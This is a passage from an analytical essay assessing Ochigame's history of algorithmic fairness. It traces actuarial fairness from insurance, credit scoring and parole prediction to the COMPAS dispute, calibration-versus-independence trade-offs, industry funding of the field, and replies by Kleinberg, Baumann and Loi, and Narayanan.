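Two bills before Congress in 1983 would have closed the gap by banning sex-based prices in every kind of insurance. In June, *Time* gave them a better than even chance of passing. Industry lobbyists first offered to help draft a compromise, but withdrew the offer after most insurance executives vowed to fight. Aetna published more than a dozen notices titled "Our case for Sex Discrimination". A trade association warned that the bills would immediately cost the industry $14.5 billion and bankrupt some companies. By the end of the year, the bills had no prospect of passing.

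Ochigame attributes the defeat to the industry's promotion of actuarial fairness, and MIT News' *One nation under contract* (2021) summarises Horan's book similarly. The details in Horan's dissertation suggest a more mixed explanation. Aetna did defend discrimination as fair, but the industry also warned women about their premiums and legislators about bankruptcies. Horan adds that activists were exhausted after the failure of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equality between the sexes in the constitution. The industry's money and its warnings about cost may have mattered as much as the principle of actuarial fairness.

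NOW later lost lawsuits against Metropolitan Life and Mutual of Omaha, and at the end of the 1980s only Montana had a general unisex insurance law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 ended sex-based pricing in health insurance. California banned it in car insurance from 2019, as a handful of other states had done, but it remains legal in much of the American market. The European Union has prohibited it in all insurance since 2012.

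Critics can still find accuracy a useful standard. In a 2021 essay for Boston Review, Horan cites a 2017 ProPublica investigation that found Californians in minority neighbourhoods paid over 10 per cent more for car insurance than people with similar risk in mainly white ones. If the comparison is sound, those prices were unfair by the insurers' own principle. Horan also reports that all but a few states allowed insurers to set prices by credit score, a measure that lenders had already defended as fair.

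### Credit and parole

Until the 1960s, American credit bureaus relied largely on reports of a person's "character", gathered in interviews. According to the historian Josh Lauer, whose work Ochigame summarises, sellers of statistical scoring then promoted it as a replacement for these reports. A scorecard gives points for facts about an applicant, such as years in the same job, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. Because a scorecard applies the same rule to everyone, it was easy to present as fairer than an interviewer's impressions.

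The social scientist Martha Poon shows that Fair, Isaac & Company faced a proposal to ban the scorecards it sold in the 1970s, when Congress was considering how far to extend the law against discrimination in lending. The company responded by stressing the scorecards' statistical objectivity, and helped to establish scoring as the proper way for lenders to show that they were obeying the law. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act came to give scoring systems a special status, letting a lender use age as a predictor if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not mark down elderly applicants.

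Fair, Isaac's success resembles the insurers' victory, but lenders and insurers faced different limits. The credit act forbids lenders to use race or sex against an applicant, however well either predicts default. Insurers, however, kept the right to price by sex because it predicted claims. Lenders could still use other facts that differ between groups, so leaving race and sex out of a scorecard did not guarantee equal results.

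In the 1920s and 1930s, sociologists in Chicago proposed that parole boards use statistics to predict which prisoners in Illinois would do well on release. Ochigame follows the critical theorist Bernard Harcourt, who finds that such methods spread across the country only in the 1980s, along with "selective incapacitation", the policy of imprisoning people for longer if they seem likely to reoffend. The American prison population rose sharply in the same period, though Ochigame calls the relationship complex and does not claim that prediction caused the rise.

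The insurers' best arguments do not apply to prisons. Prisoners cannot switch to another parole board, so a board that ignores a risk factor faces no adverse selection. A high score means more time in prison, even for a prisoner who would not have reoffended. That harm was at the centre of the later dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

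## Does the argument hold for machine learning fairness?

Ochigame concedes that, unlike the insurers of the 1970s, computer scientists now usually define fairness separately from accuracy and ask how much it reduces accuracy or profit. For example, *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) warns of "challenging tradeoffs" between fairness and accuracy, and between different kinds of fairness.

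Ochigame's main objection still applies, because the new definitions of fairness don't cover whether to sort people by risk at all. A typical researcher assumes that a court or bank will do so, and looks for the most accurate method that keeps the difference between groups below some limit. The researcher can tighten the limit or measure the difference differently, but the court still detains people because of a prediction.

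Talk of trade-offs can also mislead. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) criticises the common assumption that a trade-off between two formal measures corresponds directly to a conflict between two social values. For instance, making a court's scores worse at predicting arrests does not necessarily make anyone less safe, because arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

### From premiums to risk scores

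Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, connect the old dispute to the new one by treating an insurance premium as a prediction. They write *Y* for what happens to a person, such as a claim, *Ŷ* for the premium or score, and *S* for the person's group. Their version of calibration within groups is E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Ŷ* = *ŷ*] = *ŷ*. For example, if an insurer charges some members of a group $200, their claims must average $200. Independence requires *Ŷ* to have the same distribution in every group.

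Actuarial fairness corresponds to calibration, and solidarity to independence. In the earlier example of two groups that cost $100 and $200 a person, charging each group its own cost satisfies calibration, and charging everyone $150 satisfies independence. The match depends on how finely the insurer divides its customers. If it treats them all as one group, a flat price also satisfies calibration, because premiums only have to cover total claims. Independence between men and women still lets an insurer charge by age. Independence amounts to full solidarity only if the insurer applies it to every characteristic that could affect the price.

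Fröhlich and Williamson argue that choosing between the two principles means deciding which risks people should be held responsible for, and that this cannot be settled with statistics. Researchers knew by the 1960s that smokers died considerably younger, but life insurers did not widely charge them more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less acceptable.

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts face a similar conflict when they use risk scores. Suppose a court scores 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, with these invented results:

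| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high risk | 50 | 25 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Scored low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders scored high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders scored low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The scores are calibrated, because a high score means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups and a low score means a 20 per cent chance. They do not have equal error rates, because among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in group B. They do not satisfy independence either, since half of group A scores high and only a quarter of group B does.

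Better programming would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders who score high. The share of non-reoffenders who score high is then

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

For group A this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33 per cent. If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, then *f* or *t* must also differ, unless high scores are always right or always wrong.

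The court could satisfy independence by choosing 25 of group A's high scorers at random and moving them to the low category. On average 15 of them would reoffend. The scores would then no longer be calibrated, because a low score would mean a 33 per cent chance of reoffending in group A but still 20 per cent in group B.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that the tool's false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but were flagged as high risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that the tool was equally accurate for both races. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg 2022), a survey of criticisms of fairness research, recounts how scholars came to see that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, because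 the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

Fröhlich and Williamson find such results less surprising because actuarial fairness and solidarity had long conflicted in insurance. ProPublica complained about unequal error rates, whereas solidarity corresponds to independence, but insurance has a precedent for ProPublica's complaint too. The analyst who matched 84 per cent of older men with women who died in the same year compared people who had the same outcome but faced different prices, much as ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend.

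The invented example also shows what Ochigame means by an unstated issue. If the court released all 200 people, it would satisfy independence and equal error rates, since it would flag nobody in either group. A designer who wanted the most accurate system would reject this option, because the scores are right about 145 people and treating everyone as low risk would be right about only 130. But if the court detains all 75 high scorers, it detains 30 people who would not have reoffended along with 45 who would. Choosing the system by accuracy means treating a needless detention as exactly as bad as the release of someone who reoffends, and nothing in the data supports that judgment.

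Narayanan makes the related point that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, people could still object to COMPAS on the grounds that the state should punish people for crimes they have committed instead of detaining them for crimes they might commit. He does not take a side on that objection, but he thinks the focus on racial gaps has drawn attention away from it.

### Fairness as a property of decisions

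*Beyond Legitimation* (2018), by Ochigame and four colleagues, had already argued against treating fairness as a property of algorithms. According to Weinberg, the paper objected that risk scores predict recorded arrests and convictions, not crime itself, an objection Ochigame repeated in 2019. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a perfectly calibrated score will exaggerate how much the groups' behaviour differs. The paper also argued that researchers who explain a model by listing its steps can leave out its assumptions, such as criminological theories that favour imprisonment.

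In Ochigame and their colleagues' view, fairness is a property of decisions, which people make in particular social contexts and justify from their own ethical and political commitments. The same score might be fair for choosing whom to remind of a court date and unfair for choosing whom to jail, so no company could truthfully sell an algorithm as "fair" for every purpose. They feared that calling an algorithm "fair" would make the existing system look legitimate and draw attention away from other reforms, such as abolishing money bail and shortening sentences.

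The formal criteria can still be useful if this argument is right. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, treats unequal error rates as a meaningful warning that a whole system may discriminate, but does not recommend that designers treat equal rates as a requirement. On this view, ProPublica's finding is a good reason to investigate COMPAS, but equalising its error rates would not be enough to justify using it.

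Other researchers in the field were making similar criticisms. *The Myth in the Methodology*, a machine learning workshop paper by Green and Hu, argued that optimising a universal measure of fairness could not resolve political and ethical questions. *Interventions Over Predictions*, by Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), was presented at the field's main conference and questioned the case for actuarial risk assessment in criminal justice. Ochigame acknowledges critics "within and without" the field, so the charge of leaving the main question unstated is best read as applying to the promoters of formal definitions.

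### Who paid for the research?

Ochigame calls the field "corporate-sponsored" in the essay's first sentence, and later says more cautiously that Silicon Valley firms sometimes sponsor its champions. Ochigame gives no source for either statement.

Ochigame had published better evidence six weeks earlier in The Intercept. Cynthia Dwork told them that Microsoft managers had encouraged her work on fairness because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Google, Facebook and Microsoft helped sponsor the field's main conference, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme with the US National Science Foundation. Microsoft also lobbied for laws requiring technical tests of facial recognition for bias, while San Francisco and other cities were banning the technology.

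Other documents fit this account. In *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (2018), Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz thank Google's Trust & Safety team for helping to fund their meeting on algorithmic fairness at Berkeley. *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* (2018), a commentary on that year's conference, observes that few of its papers directly criticised large technology companies and that many instead examined software used by city governments.

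But companies did not fund everything, and their money did not always buy agreement. Ochigame cites two papers as examples of the field: Dwork's, which came from Microsoft, and one by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and several economists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues returned to the subject in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) and thanked three charitable foundations for funding their work on it. The programme that Amazon co-sponsored funded Weinberg's survey, which is highly critical of the field. Weinberg still thinks funding shapes which questions researchers ask, and notes that the programme assumed from the start that AI was beneficial.

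### Three replies

Kleinberg and colleagues, who include Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offer the most direct defence of algorithms. Mullainathan had made the case to Ochigame in the 2019 class. They argue that it is hard to prove a person has discriminated, because an employer can lie about why they rejected someone and may not know the real reason. But investigators can rerun a computer program after changing one fact about the applicant. They can also check what data the designers used and what outcome they told the program to predict. This helps them work out whether a gap between groups comes from the designers' choices or from inequality elsewhere, such as underfunded schools.

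This benefit depends on regulation. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep their data and records, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. They also argue that hiding race from a program can make it less fair. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a program needs to know each student's race to correct for this.

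Their argument is a good answer to the view that technical work on fairness can only protect companies, because it would give people evidence to use against those companies. It is a weaker answer to Ochigame's question of whether to classify people at all. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a simulation in which an algorithm would let New York courts jail 42 per cent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail. However, Narayanan quotes another result from the same research, in which courts use the algorithm to jail as many people as before and reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent. Courts could use the algorithm for either policy, so somebody still has to choose how many people to jail.

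*Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), a commentary on work by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, describes their moral case for a formal criterion in private insurance. They defend sufficiency, which is closely related to calibration within groups. They reason that a voluntary exchange is fair if each side receives something of equal value, so a premium should match the customer's expected cost. Nobody can measure one person's expected cost because of the reference class problem, but an insurer can check whether men and women who pay the same premium claim the same amount on average.

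Baumann and Loi openly assume that customers share the cost of bad luck but owe nothing towards other people's higher risks. A supporter of solidarity would reject that assumption, but because it is explicit, readers can see exactly where they disagree. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes this research, Baumann (2025) also aims to reveal the moral choices implicit in technical definitions. People can therefore propose a formal definition without hiding its politics, even if insurers in the 1970s did hide them.

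Regulators have sometimes been less explicit about what fairness means. Draft rules in Colorado and New York would make insurers test whether outside data about customers stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, neither draft defines fairness, which leaves insurers room to interpret the rules. The Kansas regulator's 1909 definition left similar room for interpretation.

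The third reply comes from the history of testing. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell (2019), whose work Weinberg summarises, found that disputes over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s led researchers to define fairness between groups mathematically. Those researchers discovered decades before COMPAS that some of their definitions were incompatible, and critics were already objecting that numbers could not capture fairness.

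Ochigame's contrast between the 1970s and the present is therefore accurate for insurers but not for the period as a whole. Omitting test researchers matters because they separated fairness from accuracy and are much closer forerunners of today's computer scientists than insurers are. Including them would have given Ochigame better evidence that today's definitions have a history, but made the insurance industry less central to it. Hutchinson and Mitchell support another of Ochigame's claims, since they found that work on test fairness gradually lost touch with the needs of society, politics and law as researchers searched for an unambiguous definition.

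### How later scholars have used the essay

Weinberg reviewed 58 critical works published between 2015 and 2021 and sorted their objections into nine themes, including the use of fairness research to avoid regulation. The introduction relies on Ochigame to argue that the COMPAS dispute hides the older origins of algorithmic fairness. Weinberg retells Ochigame's history without testing it. This includes the claim that disputes over slave revolts at sea shaped the idea of risk, which the *Creole* rulings do little to support.

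Narayanan cites Ochigame only to show how old the idea is, but he reaches several of the same conclusions from inside the field. He describes writing the fairness textbook as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", and judges that the movement has done little to prevent harm. One reason he gives is depoliticisation. Some researchers hoped that technical language would let them avoid partisan arguments about redistribution, but no formula can determine how much inequality a company should correct. In the areas journalists studied in 2016, for example, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan thinks the public should debate how much of that gap Amazon should close, and that scholars cannot settle the question by choosing a definition of fairness.

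He also agrees that companies co-opted the movement, because adjusting an algorithm threatened them less than wider reform. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video interview tool, it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. This closely fits the pattern Ochigame describes, since the companies discuss bias but avoid the question of whether their products work.

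However, Narayanan credits a coalition of civil rights groups, academics and journalists with starting the movement, and says that companies co-opted it afterwards. In the pattern Ochigame describes, companies and researchers promote definitions of fairness, and activists resist them. If Narayanan is right, some activists supported the definitions from the beginning.

Narayanan also credits the movement with a few successes. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program that was biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. Critics often suggest that such small reforms prevent larger ones, a claim Narayanan calls "hard to test empirically". Ochigame's political argument partly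 depends on that claim, but the essay gives no evidence from machine learning to establish it.

Ochigame proposes studying whole decision-making institutions, which he calls algorithmic bureaucracies. These include the officials who set a system's goals, the staff who use its predictions and the people who need a way to appeal. Studying the algorithm alone is too narrow because, in a case like Kentucky's, it would miss the cause of a racial disparity. After the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, both groups saw similar increases in release.

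Narayanan doubts formal definitions of fairness, but he wants more calculation in some parts of these institutions. He points to a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers are one way to weigh the 30 needless detentions in the invented example against the 45 people who would have reoffended. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.
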